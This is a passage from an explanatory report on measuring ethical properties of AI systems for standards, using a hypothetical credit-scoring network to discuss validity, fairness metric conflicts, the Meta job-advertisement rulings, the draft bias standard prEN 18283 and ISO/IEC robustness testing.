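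Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between different assessors because it matters less for quantitative methods, but it matters a great deal for certification. If two appeals officers read the same file and only one overturns the refusal, the appeals figure depends on which officer handles the case. The bank could test this by giving both officers the same hundred files. Reliability is usually easier to establish than validity, so a committee may be tempted to settle for it. But an appeals figure that stays at 1% every quarter is reliable even if it misses nine out of ten wrongful refusals.

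### Generative AI as a social-science problem

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images, are harder to measure than a credit score because their output is more varied. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating these systems is a social-science measurement problem. They distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, including a list of what to count. The instruments are the tools used for counting, such as instructions for human annotators, and the measurements are the results.

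Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and a tester wants to know how often it demeans people. At the background level, "demeaning" covers every social group and every kind of insult. Wallach and colleagues narrow the term by choosing particular groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and particular patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Annotators count how often each pattern occurs, and the tester adds up the counts. The annotators could be linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers, who may need more training.

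People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out being called "inspirational", an example few engineers would think of. They can do so by reading the definition, without understanding any code, which Wallach and colleagues see as a major advantage of writing the definition separately. Separate definitions would also suit standards committees, which already publish terminology and test methods as different kinds of standard. Consumer groups could concentrate on the definition and leave most of the test method to engineers.

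According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, give only a general definition of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to interpret it themselves and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear what a score on either test means. Wallach and colleagues support their case with examples rather than evidence that teams who follow the framework build better systems. They admit that nobody has a definitive answer to how much validity is enough, though they would demand more evidence when the stakes are high.

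Developers now often use one language model to grade another's output, which makes the grading model a measuring instrument that needs validating too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's framework. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends it to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and models how failures compound when the evaluation is an automated pipeline with several stages. As a rough illustration, if three stages are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time.

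### What researchers have measured so far

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed the measures that computing researchers have proposed for eleven ethical principles. They searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, and added some influential older ones. After screening 1,618 papers by title and abstract, they read 593 in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures. For each measure, they recorded which part of a system it examined and which hazards and harms it might signal.

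About 90% of the measures concerned four principles: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). The rest covered dignity, autonomy, responsibility, sustainability and three other principles. Most measures assessed the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), and some assessed both. Only about a quarter assessed how people interact with the output, probably because researchers can test a model on a laptop, while finding out what happened to the people it affected takes much more time and money.

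Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers discussed what value should count as unacceptable. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced.

The review stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on generative AI. It covers what researchers publish, which may differ from what companies do. Assigning hazards and harms to measures also took a lot of interpretation, most of it by the lead author. These limits could change the percentages, but they don't explain why none of the 257 papers followed a component's measurement through to a harm.

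Rismani and colleagues suggest placing each measure in a chain borrowed from safety engineering. A component of the system has an attribute, which is something observable about it, and a measure puts a number on the attribute. If the number falls outside an acceptable range, there is a hazard, and the hazard may lead to harm. One of their examples is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, such as loan approvals. With invented figures for the bank, the chain looks like this:

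| Step | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Component | The network's output |
| Attribute | How approvals are spread across groups |
| Measure | Approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group: 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70 |
| Hazard | The disadvantaged group systematically gets fewer loans |
| Harm | Someone who would have repaid can't pay the deposit on a flat |

The bank can calculate the 0.70 in an afternoon. Someone then has to decide how low the ratio can go before it counts as a hazard, and a common rule of thumb is 0.80. To establish harm, the bank would also have to find out how many of the people it refused would have repaid, whether they found another lender and what they went without. A standard that requires only the ratio covers the chain as far as the measure. This may still be worthwhile, but the result is not a measurement of harm.

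### The AI Ethics Impact Group's model

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) is one of the most detailed attempts to get all the way from values to observations. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group, which included philosophers, computer scientists and engineers. Their model has four levels. Values are general ethical concerns, criteria define what fulfils or violates a value, indicators show whether a criterion is met, and observables are the graded answers an assessor can give for each indicator.

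Take transparency. The group proposes three criteria: disclosure of where the data came from, disclosure of the properties of the model, and accessibility. One of the indicators asks who has access to information about the data and the model. The observables, from best to worst, are:

- everyone
- all people directly affected
- only intermediaries such as regulators, watchdogs, researchers and courts
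- nobody

An assessor could grade the bank on this fairly easily. If the bank gives the information to its regulator but not to applicants, it gets the third answer. Other indicators include whether the developers documented where the data came from and whether they tested their explanations on the people meant to understand them.

The group then combines the grades into one letter per value, from A to G, and prints the six letters on a label like a fridge's energy efficiency label. It considered averaging the grades, which would let a high grade on one indicator make up for a low grade on another. It chose minimum requirements instead, so a system must reach a certain level on every indicator to earn a letter. The group argues that the indicators are all necessary and can't replace one another. For example, if a developer checks a system for bias and then ignores the results, the effect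 is the same as if nobody had checked. The drawback is that a provider with one weak indicator gains nothing by improving the others, so the group suggests adding a plus sign for indicators above the minimum.

The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledges that this leaves much to judgement. People have to negotiate at every level, because they can't logically deduce the criteria from the value or the indicators from the criteria. In the group's example, everyone wants a lake to have good water quality, but residents who drink the water want little phosphate in it, while those who fish there want more because it feeds the fish. Measuring the phosphate exactly doesn't settle which of them is right. The group also leaves it to regulators and users to decide which letter rating is good enough for a given use.

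The group describes its examples as drafts, and some have problems. The top answer to one justice indicator requires several fairness metrics to hold at once, which is generally impossible for a useful system if groups of borrowers repay at different rates. Many indicators also record whether a document or procedure exists. The bank could get the best grade for access by publishing everything about its data, while most of the applicants it refused still did not know why. The model makes the value judgements visible and gives assessors the same questions to answer, which should improve reliability, but its validity depends on indicators that still need testing.

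### IEEE 7010 and well-being

The IEEE 7010 standard, published in 2020, assesses AI systems by how they change people's lives. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who describe the standard in *IEEE 7010*, were members of the working group that wrote it. The standard defines well-being broadly and divides it into twelve domains, including health, work, community, education, the economy and satisfaction with life. For each domain, it offers sample indicators from validated well-being surveys, so an organisation doesn't have to invent its own.

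The assessment has five activities. The organisation analyses its system and asks users and other affected people what effects they expect. It chooses indicators and sets them out on a dashboard, with a source and a reason for each. It then collects data before people encounter the system and at intervals afterwards, and does the same with a similar population for comparison. It uses the results to improve the system, then repeats and refines the process.

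For the bank, the dashboard might include applicants' financial security, stress and satisfaction with life. Suppose that a year later the people it refused are more stressed than those it accepted. That alone wouldn't show that the refusals caused the stress, because people in financial trouble are more likely both to be refused and to be stressed. The bank could better estimate the effect of a refusal by comparing applicants who scored just below its cut-off with those who scored just above, since the two groups should be very similar in other ways. Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to attribute changes to a particular system, but see this as a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it.

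This approach deals with the main gap that Rismani and colleagues found, because it tries to observe effects on people. But many validated indicators describe whole countries, and they can lose some of their validity when organisations adapt them, as IEEE 7010 allows, to the smaller number of people a system affects. A survey question that works for comparing countries may not detect the effect of one refused loan. Collecting the data also creates a privacy problem, because a bank that has just refused someone a loan would be asking about their health and state of mind.

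IEEE 7010 leaves the organisation to choose the indicators, decide how to weigh a gain in one domain against a loss in another, and decide how to act on the results. It is also a recommended practice, which in IEEE's system means that it recommends actions rather than requiring them. There were no examples of its use when Schiff and colleagues wrote. IEEE (2020) lists it as an active standard, and the IEEE Standards Association's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* continues the work.

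### When an indicator becomes a target

All of these indicators can become less reliable once people have a reason to improve them, a problem often called Goodhart's law. For example, many US school districts used scores based on pupils' test results to allocate resources and decide which teachers to keep. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated the scores and that teachers taught to the test instead of designing a broader curriculum. This made test results a less reliable guide to good teaching.

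Suppose a standard told banks to reduce the share of refusals they overturn on appeal. A bank could do this by improving its network, which would lower W in the formula above. It could also hide the appeal form, which would lower A, or tell officers to reject more appeals, which would lower S, and either would be much cheaper. If the number of appeals halves, the figure halves too, and the bank appears to have improved without lending to any more people.

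An indicator can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 workshop at Stanford where the economist Susan Athey warned that improving a short-term measure can work directly against the long-term outcome. Other participants noted that progress on a single metric may overstate what a system can do in the real world, and some recommended using several metrics.

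Neural networks make this problem worse, because training consists of improving a number. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, quote an expert who suggested that if developers had reliable numerical criteria for moral concerns, they could write them into the function that the system optimises. Reliable criteria are hard to develop, however. A network trained to keep appeals low might learn to refuse people who seem unlikely to appeal, without anyone at the bank intending it.

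A standard can reduce the manipulation of indicators but probably not eliminate it. It could require several indicators that are hard to manipulate together, such as the appeals figure, the number of appeals and the results of lending to a random sample. An outside body could also run some of the tests without telling the provider in advance which ones. Withholding that information conflicts somewhat with the idea that a provider should know exactly what it must do to comply.

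### Can a number capture dignity?

Some critics would say that searching for better indicators of certain values is a mistake. Jenkins and Nericcio recall that Plato calculated a just person's life to be exactly 729 times happier than an unjust person's, a figure few people would accept today. Aristotle thought different subjects allow different degrees of precision, and ethics has often seemed one of the least precise.

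A further objection is that scoring a value turns it into something people can trade, which a better questionnaire would not fix. Immanuel Kant held that whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while dignity has no equivalent. If the bank scores its treatment of applicants 7 out of 10 for dignity, it encourages managers to ask how much profit another point would cost. The score also implies that treating most applicants well can make up for humiliating a few.

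This seems right about some uses of numbers, especially averages and overall scores, but it is less convincing as a reason not to measure at all. Rismani and colleagues found researchers using dehumanisation scales, questionnaires that ask people whether an AI system made them feel like an object or less than fully human. The answers are subjective, and Rismani and colleagues think it would be wrong to optimise a system for them, but warn that ignoring them could mean missing signs of harm. If a third of refused applicants say that the bank treated them as less than human, the bank has a reason to investigate, regardless of exactly how the answers relate to dignity.

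The American healthcare case supports this reply. The share of Black patients in a programme is a crude number that doesn't measure injustice, but researchers could tell from it that something was wrong. So they compared patients' costs with their actual health and found the cause.

A good result on a dignity indicator deserves less trust than a bad one, because an applicant who never learns that the network marked them down for their neighbourhood may report feeling well treated. A standard could therefore require a provider to investigate when the indicator looks bad, without accepting a good result as proof that the system respects people. Jenkins and Nericcio's proposed "Human Impact Scorecard" is similarly mixed, in that it can include written assessments alongside numbers. It draws on the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which judges how well people's lives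 are going by what they are able to do and be. An auditor would find it harder to compare two banks with such a scorecard than with a single score, but a bank could describe a humiliating refusal without first having to assign it a score.

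## Choosing a fairness measure when the measures conflict

Fairness is much easier to put into numbers than dignity. Almost half of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concern fairness. A bank could calculate many of them with a spreadsheet, and two auditors with the same data would get the same figures. But the same network can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Researchers have proved that when groups repay at different rates, no network a bank could realistically build will satisfy all the common measures, so someone has to choose between them.

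### Four measures applied to one network

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 60 would. These shares, 0.80 and 0.60, are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that the tester knows who would repay, including among the people the bank refuses, perhaps from a random trial like the one described earlier. The network produces these results:

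| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Would not repay | 20 | 40 |
| Approved | 80 | 60 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 54 |
| Approved and would not repay | 8 | 6 |

To write the measures in symbols, let D = 1 if the bank approves an applicant and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay (both are 0 otherwise), and let G be the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the bank approves.

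Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds if the bank approves the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

It fails here, because the approval rates are 0.80 and 0.60.

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who would repay. It holds if they have the same chance of approval in both groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This chance is the true positive rate (TPR). It is 0.90 in both groups (72/80 in group A and 54/60 in group B), so equal opportunity holds.

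Predictive equality makes the same comparison for people who would not repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would not repay that the bank approves. It is 8/20 = 0.40 in group A and 6/40 = 0.15 in group B, so predictive equality fails.

Predictive parity starts from the bank's decision. It holds if an approved applicant is equally likely to repay whichever group they come from:

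P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV). In group A, 72 of the 80 people approved repay, and in group B, 54 of the 60 approved do. The PPV is 0.90 in both groups, so predictive parity holds.

The bank could truthfully say that good applicants have the same chance of a loan in either group, and that its approvals are equally reliable for both groups. A campaigner could truthfully reply that group B gets a quarter fewer loans.

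### Why better engineering does not remove the conflict

It is tempting to think that a better network would satisfy all four measures. It would not, because the quantities depend on one another. Let N be the number of applicants in a group and p its base rate. Then pN people would repay, and the bank approves TPR × pN of them. Another (1 − p)N people would not repay, and the bank approves FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Since PPV is the share of approved people who repay, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of approved people who don't repay divided by the number who do:

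(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

N cancels out. Solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The FPR is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to show that a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have equal error rates in groups with different base rates. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, p/(1 − p) still differs, so the FPRs must differ too. There are exceptions when no approved borrower defaults or when the bank approves nobody who would repay, but these are of little use to a bank.

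Suppose the bank's engineers find better data on group A and cut bad loans there from 8 to 3, without refusing any more good applicants. The FPR is now 3/20 = 0.15, the same as in group B, so predictive equality holds. But 72 of the 75 people approved in group A (96%) now repay, compared with 90% in group B, so predictive parity no longer holds even though the network has improved.

Even a perfect network would not satisfy demographic parity. It would approve exactly the 80 people in group A and the 60 in group B who would repay. To approve 70 from each group, the bank would have to refuse at least ten people in group A who would repay and lend to at least ten in group B who would not.

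A similar result holds for scores, which banks often use as well as yes-or-no decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who would not repay do too.

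The proof is short. Call the average score of people who would repay s₁ and that of people who would not s₀. With calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁). If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, then so is the right-hand side, and the base rates must be equal. The exception is a perfect network, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which makes the fraction undefined.

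Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this limit holds for any method of producing the scores. It applies to a loan officer scoring applicants by hand as well as to a deep neural network.

The proofs came out of a public argument about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims held up, so the disagreement was about which kind of equality mattered. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

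### Who bears the errors

An imperfect network will make mistakes, so choosing a fairness measure partly means choosing who should bear them. Predictive parity mostly suits the lender. If approvals are equally reliable across groups, loan officers have no financial reason to distrust approved applicants from one group. Predictive parity offers little to good applicants whom the bank refuses, because positive predictive value (PPV) counts only approved applicants.

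Equal opportunity protects those people by spreading wrongful refusals evenly among applicants who would repay, so that 10% of them are refused in each group. This seems the most natural reading of "the network should not wrongly refuse people", but it does not measure how reliable a refusal is. In the example, 8 of the 20 people refused in group A would have repaid (40%), compared with 6 of the 40 in group B (15%). A refused applicant from group A can therefore complain that the bank's refusals are wrong more often for their group than for group B.

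Predictive equality is harder to interpret for loans than in criminal justice, where a false positive means treating someone who will not reoffend as dangerous. The bank approves 40% of the people in group A who would not repay and 15% of those in group B. If a loan is an opportunity, even for someone who later defaults, group A is getting an advantage. If such a loan mostly leaves people with debt, fees and a ruined credit record, the bank is harming group A. The tester cannot use a formula to decide between these views.

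Demographic parity gives group B more credit, but some good applicants in group A are refused loans and the bank's shareholders lose money. It may also harm the borrowers in group B who can't repay. A government might still think this worthwhile if group B's lower base rate of repayment results from decades of exclusion.

Chouldechova also connects an error gap to the harm it causes. Suppose judges give defendants one year in prison if the tool rates them low-risk and three years if it rates them high-risk. If the FPR is 0.20 higher for one group, its members who would not have reoffended serve an extra 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 years on average, or about five months. The same gap in a tool that assigns people to a helpful training course would have very different consequences. Even when people agree on what the errors are, they weigh them very differently. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing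 to flag a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as wrongly flagging someone else.

### How serious the conflict is in practice

These results rule out exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. If the base rates were 0.80 and 0.78 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, with PPV and TPR still at 0.90, the FPRs would be 0.40 and about 0.35. Many people would accept that difference. The measures also conflict only in certain combinations. The bank's original network satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity, and the improved one satisfied equal opportunity and predictive equality. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie worked out which sets of common definitions can hold together. This is probably more useful to a standards committee than another proof that they can't all hold.

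*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes similar responses in the research literature, where some people relax the measures until a solution exists and others prioritise some of them. But relaxing the measures has limits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a network can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With base rates of 0.80 and 0.60 and an ordinary network, the gaps will be too large to be rounding errors.

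A more fundamental reply is that the recorded base rates may be wrong. Suppose the bank's records show that 34 of the 40 people refused in group B were bad risks, but a trial finds that 20 of those 34 would have repaid. Group B's true base rate is then 0.80, the same as group A's. The bank approved only 54 of the 80 good applicants in group B, so its TPR for that group is about 0.68, not 0.90. The network therefore never satisfied equal opportunity, and the difference in base rates that seemed to justify its other gaps did not exist.

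Base rates can also be accurate and still reflect an injustice. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness toolkit, gives the example of predictive policing. A system may correctly predict more recorded crime in an area where the police make more arrests because they patrol it more heavily. Demographic parity makes more sense in such cases because it does not rely on the recorded outcome. But *Common fairness metrics* warns that it may not be a meaningful measure where the data are accurate and what they describe is not unjust. A bank would therefore have to judge why group B repays less often, which means looking at history and economics as much as at data.

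Law or context sometimes determines which measure to use. Chouldechova notes that demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The EU AI Act is much less helpful. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer found that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals but does not require AI systems to be fair. The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out. Davis and Schwemer expect any working definition under the Act to come from harmonised standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

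### Facebook's job advertisements

A dispute of this kind has already arisen under non-discrimination law. Global Witness, a campaign organisation, placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either gender and recorded who saw them. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, women made up 93% of the audience for a preschool teacher advertisement and 6% for a mechanic advertisement. The American broadcaster KVIA reports that Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa.

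Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann took the matter to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025, the institute found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports. Under EU law, a practice is indirectly discriminatory if it appears neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. According to KVIA, the institute concluded that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate.

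France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and recommended measures to make the advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling the following month, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Both authorities are equality bodies rather than courts.

Meta told the French authority that its system is meant to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. Napolitano reports that Meta compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The figures from Global Witness show a large departure from demographic parity. Meta is in effect arguing that demographic parity is the wrong measure, because men and women are not equally likely to want these jobs.

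If Meta is right about that, the natural comparison would be equal opportunity, with "would want the job" in place of "would repay". Kleinberg and colleagues had used online advertising as an example nine years earlier, and one of their conditions requires that women who really want to see an advertisement get the same average score as men who do. Suppose that women make up 15% of the people who would want a mechanic's job. If the advertisement reached interested men and women equally well, and hardly anyone else, its audience would be about 15% female. An audience that was only 6% female would then fail Meta's preferred test too, though it would pass if women made up only 6% of the interested people.

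So the dispute depends on a base rate that nobody can easily observe. A platform has to infer interest largely from what people have done before, and a woman who has never seen an advertisement for a mechanic's job has never had the chance to click on one, so her apparent lack of interest may partly be a product of the system. The comparison with magazines also seems weak, since a woman who wants to read about sport can buy the sports magazine, but she can't ask for a job advertisement she doesn't know exists. Missing a job is also much worse than missing an offer on running shoes. These are good reasons to start from who saw the advertisements and make the platform justify any difference between men and women, which is roughly how indirect discrimination law works. But they do not show that every audience should be half female.

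### ISO/IEC's guidance on bias

When fairness measures conflict, a standard could pick one, tell providers how to pick one, or only describe the measures. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), mostly describes them. It covers demographic parity, equality of opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds, which combines the previous two. It defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, objects or groups compared with others. A credit network has to be biased in this sense, because it must treat likely defaulters differently.

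ISO/IEC decline to define fairness because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature". They give the example of a policy that rejects every candidate, which is unbiased because it does not distinguish between anyone, but which qualified people would find unfair. A bank that refused every applicant would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, because the rates these measures compare would all be zero. A provider could not responsibly rely on these measures without also checking that the system is useful.

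The report also lists kinds of unfairness that the four measures miss, such as stereotyping and demeaning language. The measures only compare decisions, so they would not detect a problem with a chatbot that approves every user's request but insults half of the users.

ISO/IEC admit that a system can't always meet everyone's expectations of fairness. In one example, an admissions office wants scholarships spread fairly across regions, while a professor wants one for a particular student. ISO/IEC advise organisations to be open about their priorities and assumptions so that they can select suitable metrics. This advice is sensible but leaves a lot undecided, as their loan example shows. They write that a desirable system would correctly predict whether an applicant is an acceptable risk without contributing to the systematic exclusion of certain groups. These two aims can conflict if one group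 repays less often, and a technical report contains no requirement to resolve the conflict.

### The European draft standard on bias

The standard that may carry legal weight is prEN 18283, the European committee's draft standard on managing bias. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes its scope as bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. The draft covers bias in the data and bias from design choices in the algorithm. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, gives nearly the same scope and lists a draft dated November 2026, but does not discuss metrics or tolerances.

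The standard covers unintended bias, but it is not obvious whether that includes a gap the provider knowingly accepted. For example, a provider might specify that its network should approve the people most likely to repay, and accept that group B will get fewer loans. Discrimination law would apply either way, but the provider might argue that the standard's tests do not cover this gap.

The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano gives the fullest public account of its requirements in an opinion article for Tech Policy Press. According to her, it acknowledges that a system can't do best on every bias metric at once. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It must then choose and justify a metric for each risk, and fix its error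 tolerances before testing. It must record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

For the credit network, one entry might concern women whom the bank refuses although they would repay. The provider could choose equal opportunity as the metric and allow a gap of five percentage points between the true positive rates of women and men. Another entry might concern an ethnic minority's overall access to credit, measured by demographic parity. If the provider couldn't meet both tolerances, it would have to explain which one it had relaxed.

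Fixing the tolerances in advance is an improvement, because a provider that saw the loan results first could report the TPR and PPV, which are 0.90 in both groups, and leave out the approval rates and FPRs. Committing to a metric in writing makes this harder, although a provider can still run informal tests before it writes the profile.

Napolitano adds that the provider has to show that the system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until someone proves otherwise. This matters a great deal when samples are small. In the loan example the TPRs are identical, but they come from only 80 and 60 people who would repay. At 95% confidence, the true gap could be about ten percentage points in either direction. A conventional test would find no significant difference, so the network would pass. If the provider must show that the gap is below five points, the same data are not enough. With ten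 times as many applicants in each group, the uncertainty would shrink to about three points and the network would meet this requirement.

The drawback is that measuring fairness for small groups takes a lot of data. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, a provider needs 50,000 applications to get 1,000 from that group, and many more to compare subgroups such as older women within it. Some providers will not have that many. A committee could let them pool data or accept a wider tolerance, but a wider tolerance would protect the smallest groups least.

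On this account, the draft does not specify which metric is right. JRC had suggested letting providers choose and justify their metrics for accuracy, and the draft does much the same for fairness. Two providers could sell almost identical networks, choose different metrics for good reasons, and both comply. This is probably unavoidable in a standard that has to cover credit, hiring, education and policing. A committee could still narrow the choice for a particular use, for example by requiring lenders to report the true positive rate whatever else they measure.

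Napolitano objects that the people affected see none of this. The bias profile goes to the authorities, and an applicant has no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how large a gap it considers acceptable. In the Facebook case, an outside organisation had to run its own experiment to find the gap. Publishing the metrics, the reasons and the tolerances would reveal little about how a network works, and would at least let group B dispute the choice.

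She also reports that the draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. Outcomes can differ considerably from output. Suppose loan officers review everyone the network refuses and overturn 10 of the 20 refusals in group A, but only 4 of the 40 in group B. The network's approval rates are still 80% and 60%, but the bank's are now 90% and 64%, so the gap has grown from 20 to 26 points. The lighter requirement is understandable, because a provider can test output before it sells the system, while only the bank can see what its officers do afterwards. Even so, a network could meet every tolerance in its bias profile while the bank that uses it treats group B worse than the tests suggest.

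## Specifying and testing the risks of deep neural networks

A provider that has chosen its fairness measures still has to test the network, which requires a statement of what the network should do. With ordinary software, someone usually writes that statement before the program is built. If the bank orders a program to calculate monthly repayments, someone writes down the formula, and a tester can use it to check the program's answer for any loan. The credit-scoring network exists because nobody could write down a rule for who will repay, so the tester has no formula to check it against.

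Testers of AI systems struggle to determine the expected result, and therefore whether a test has passed or failed. Software testers call this the test oracle problem, an oracle being the source of the correct result. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, a guide from a Norwegian research centre, describes it as the main challenge in ISO/IEC's guidelines on testing AI.

Instead, the provider usually tests a network on records of past borrowers that were kept out of its training, and counts how often the network's score agrees with whether they repaid. But these records are only examples, and they leave out the people the bank refused. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, point out that nobody can test all possible loan applicants, so it is uncertain how a network will treat someone quite unlike the people in its training data.

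Piorkowski and colleagues nevertheless list five kinds of risk that a tester can measure with only the finished network and its data: poor performance, unfairness, leaks of private information, vulnerability to manipulation, and decisions that people can't explain. The list matches the bank's problems fairly well, but some of the matches are loose. For privacy, researchers measure how easily an attacker could work out personal details about the people in the training data. This differs from the intrusion an applicant feels when a lender reads their bank statements. For explanations, Piorkowski and colleagues say that the field still needs ways to assess a model from the point of view of the person who receives the explanation.

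### Properties a tester can state

Even without a full specification, a tester can state some things that should be true of any sensible credit network. The best-known is local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every input close to a given one. If f(x) is the network's decision on an application x, the network is locally robust at x within distance ε if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

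The double bars stand for the distance between two applications. Suppose the provider records income and debts in units of €10,000, defines the distance as the largest change in any one figure, and sets ε at 0.05. The network is robust for an applicant if errors of up to €500 in either or both figures would leave the decision unchanged. The tester can check this without knowing whether the applicant would repay, which makes the property attractive for a standard.

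Someone still has to choose ε and how to measure distance. It isn't obvious whether a €500 mistake in someone's income is a smaller change than one missed payment or a move to the next postcode.

It would also be wrong to require local robustness for every applicant. Any network that approves some people and refuses others has a cut-off, and a small change in income should sometimes change the result for applicants very close to it. A network that refused everyone would meet the requirement perfectly. A standard could instead require local robustness only for applicants well clear of the cut-off, or require a measurement of the share of applicants for whom it holds.

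The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. In the part on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) warn that a local guarantee covers only inputs close to the sample the tester chose. Proving that a credit-scoring network is robust for one applicant therefore does not prove that it is robust for another. Global properties hold for all possible inputs, and they are easier to define when each input has a clear meaning, as in air traffic collision avoidance. Many inputs to a credit-scoring network also have a clear meaning, so a provider could require, for example, that a higher income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same.

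ISO/IEC also note that this kind of check, which they call a stability criterion, relies on existing knowledge of the expected output. The tester has to know that the answer should be the same across the region. The missing specification is therefore still a problem, but a smaller one, because people can usually agree that a typing error shouldn't decide who gets a loan, even if they can't say who deserves one.

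### The methods in ISO/IEC 24029

In the overview that opens the series, ISO/IEC (2021) call an AI system robust if it keeps performing equally well whatever the conditions. They divide the methods for assessing it into statistical, formal and empirical methods. With each method, testing starts with a stated goal and a test plan, and ends with a decision on whether the network has met the goal.

A statistical method compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions. Suppose the network is right about 88% of past borrowers. The tester then adds realistic errors to the same records, such as swapped digits or a missing month of income, and accuracy falls to 85%. A draft of the third part (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the organisation to set a threshold before the test and counts the system as robust if the drop is smaller. This three-point drop would pass if the threshold were five points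 but fail if it were two. The organisation chooses the threshold itself and has to justify it.

An average drop in accuracy can also hide which people are affected. If a tenth of applicants have irregular incomes and all the new mistakes affect them, an overall drop of three percentage points is a drop of 30 points for that group. The draft lets the organisation divide the data and test each part against its own threshold, but the organisation chooses how to divide it. ISO/IEC list the draft as under development, with voting closed.

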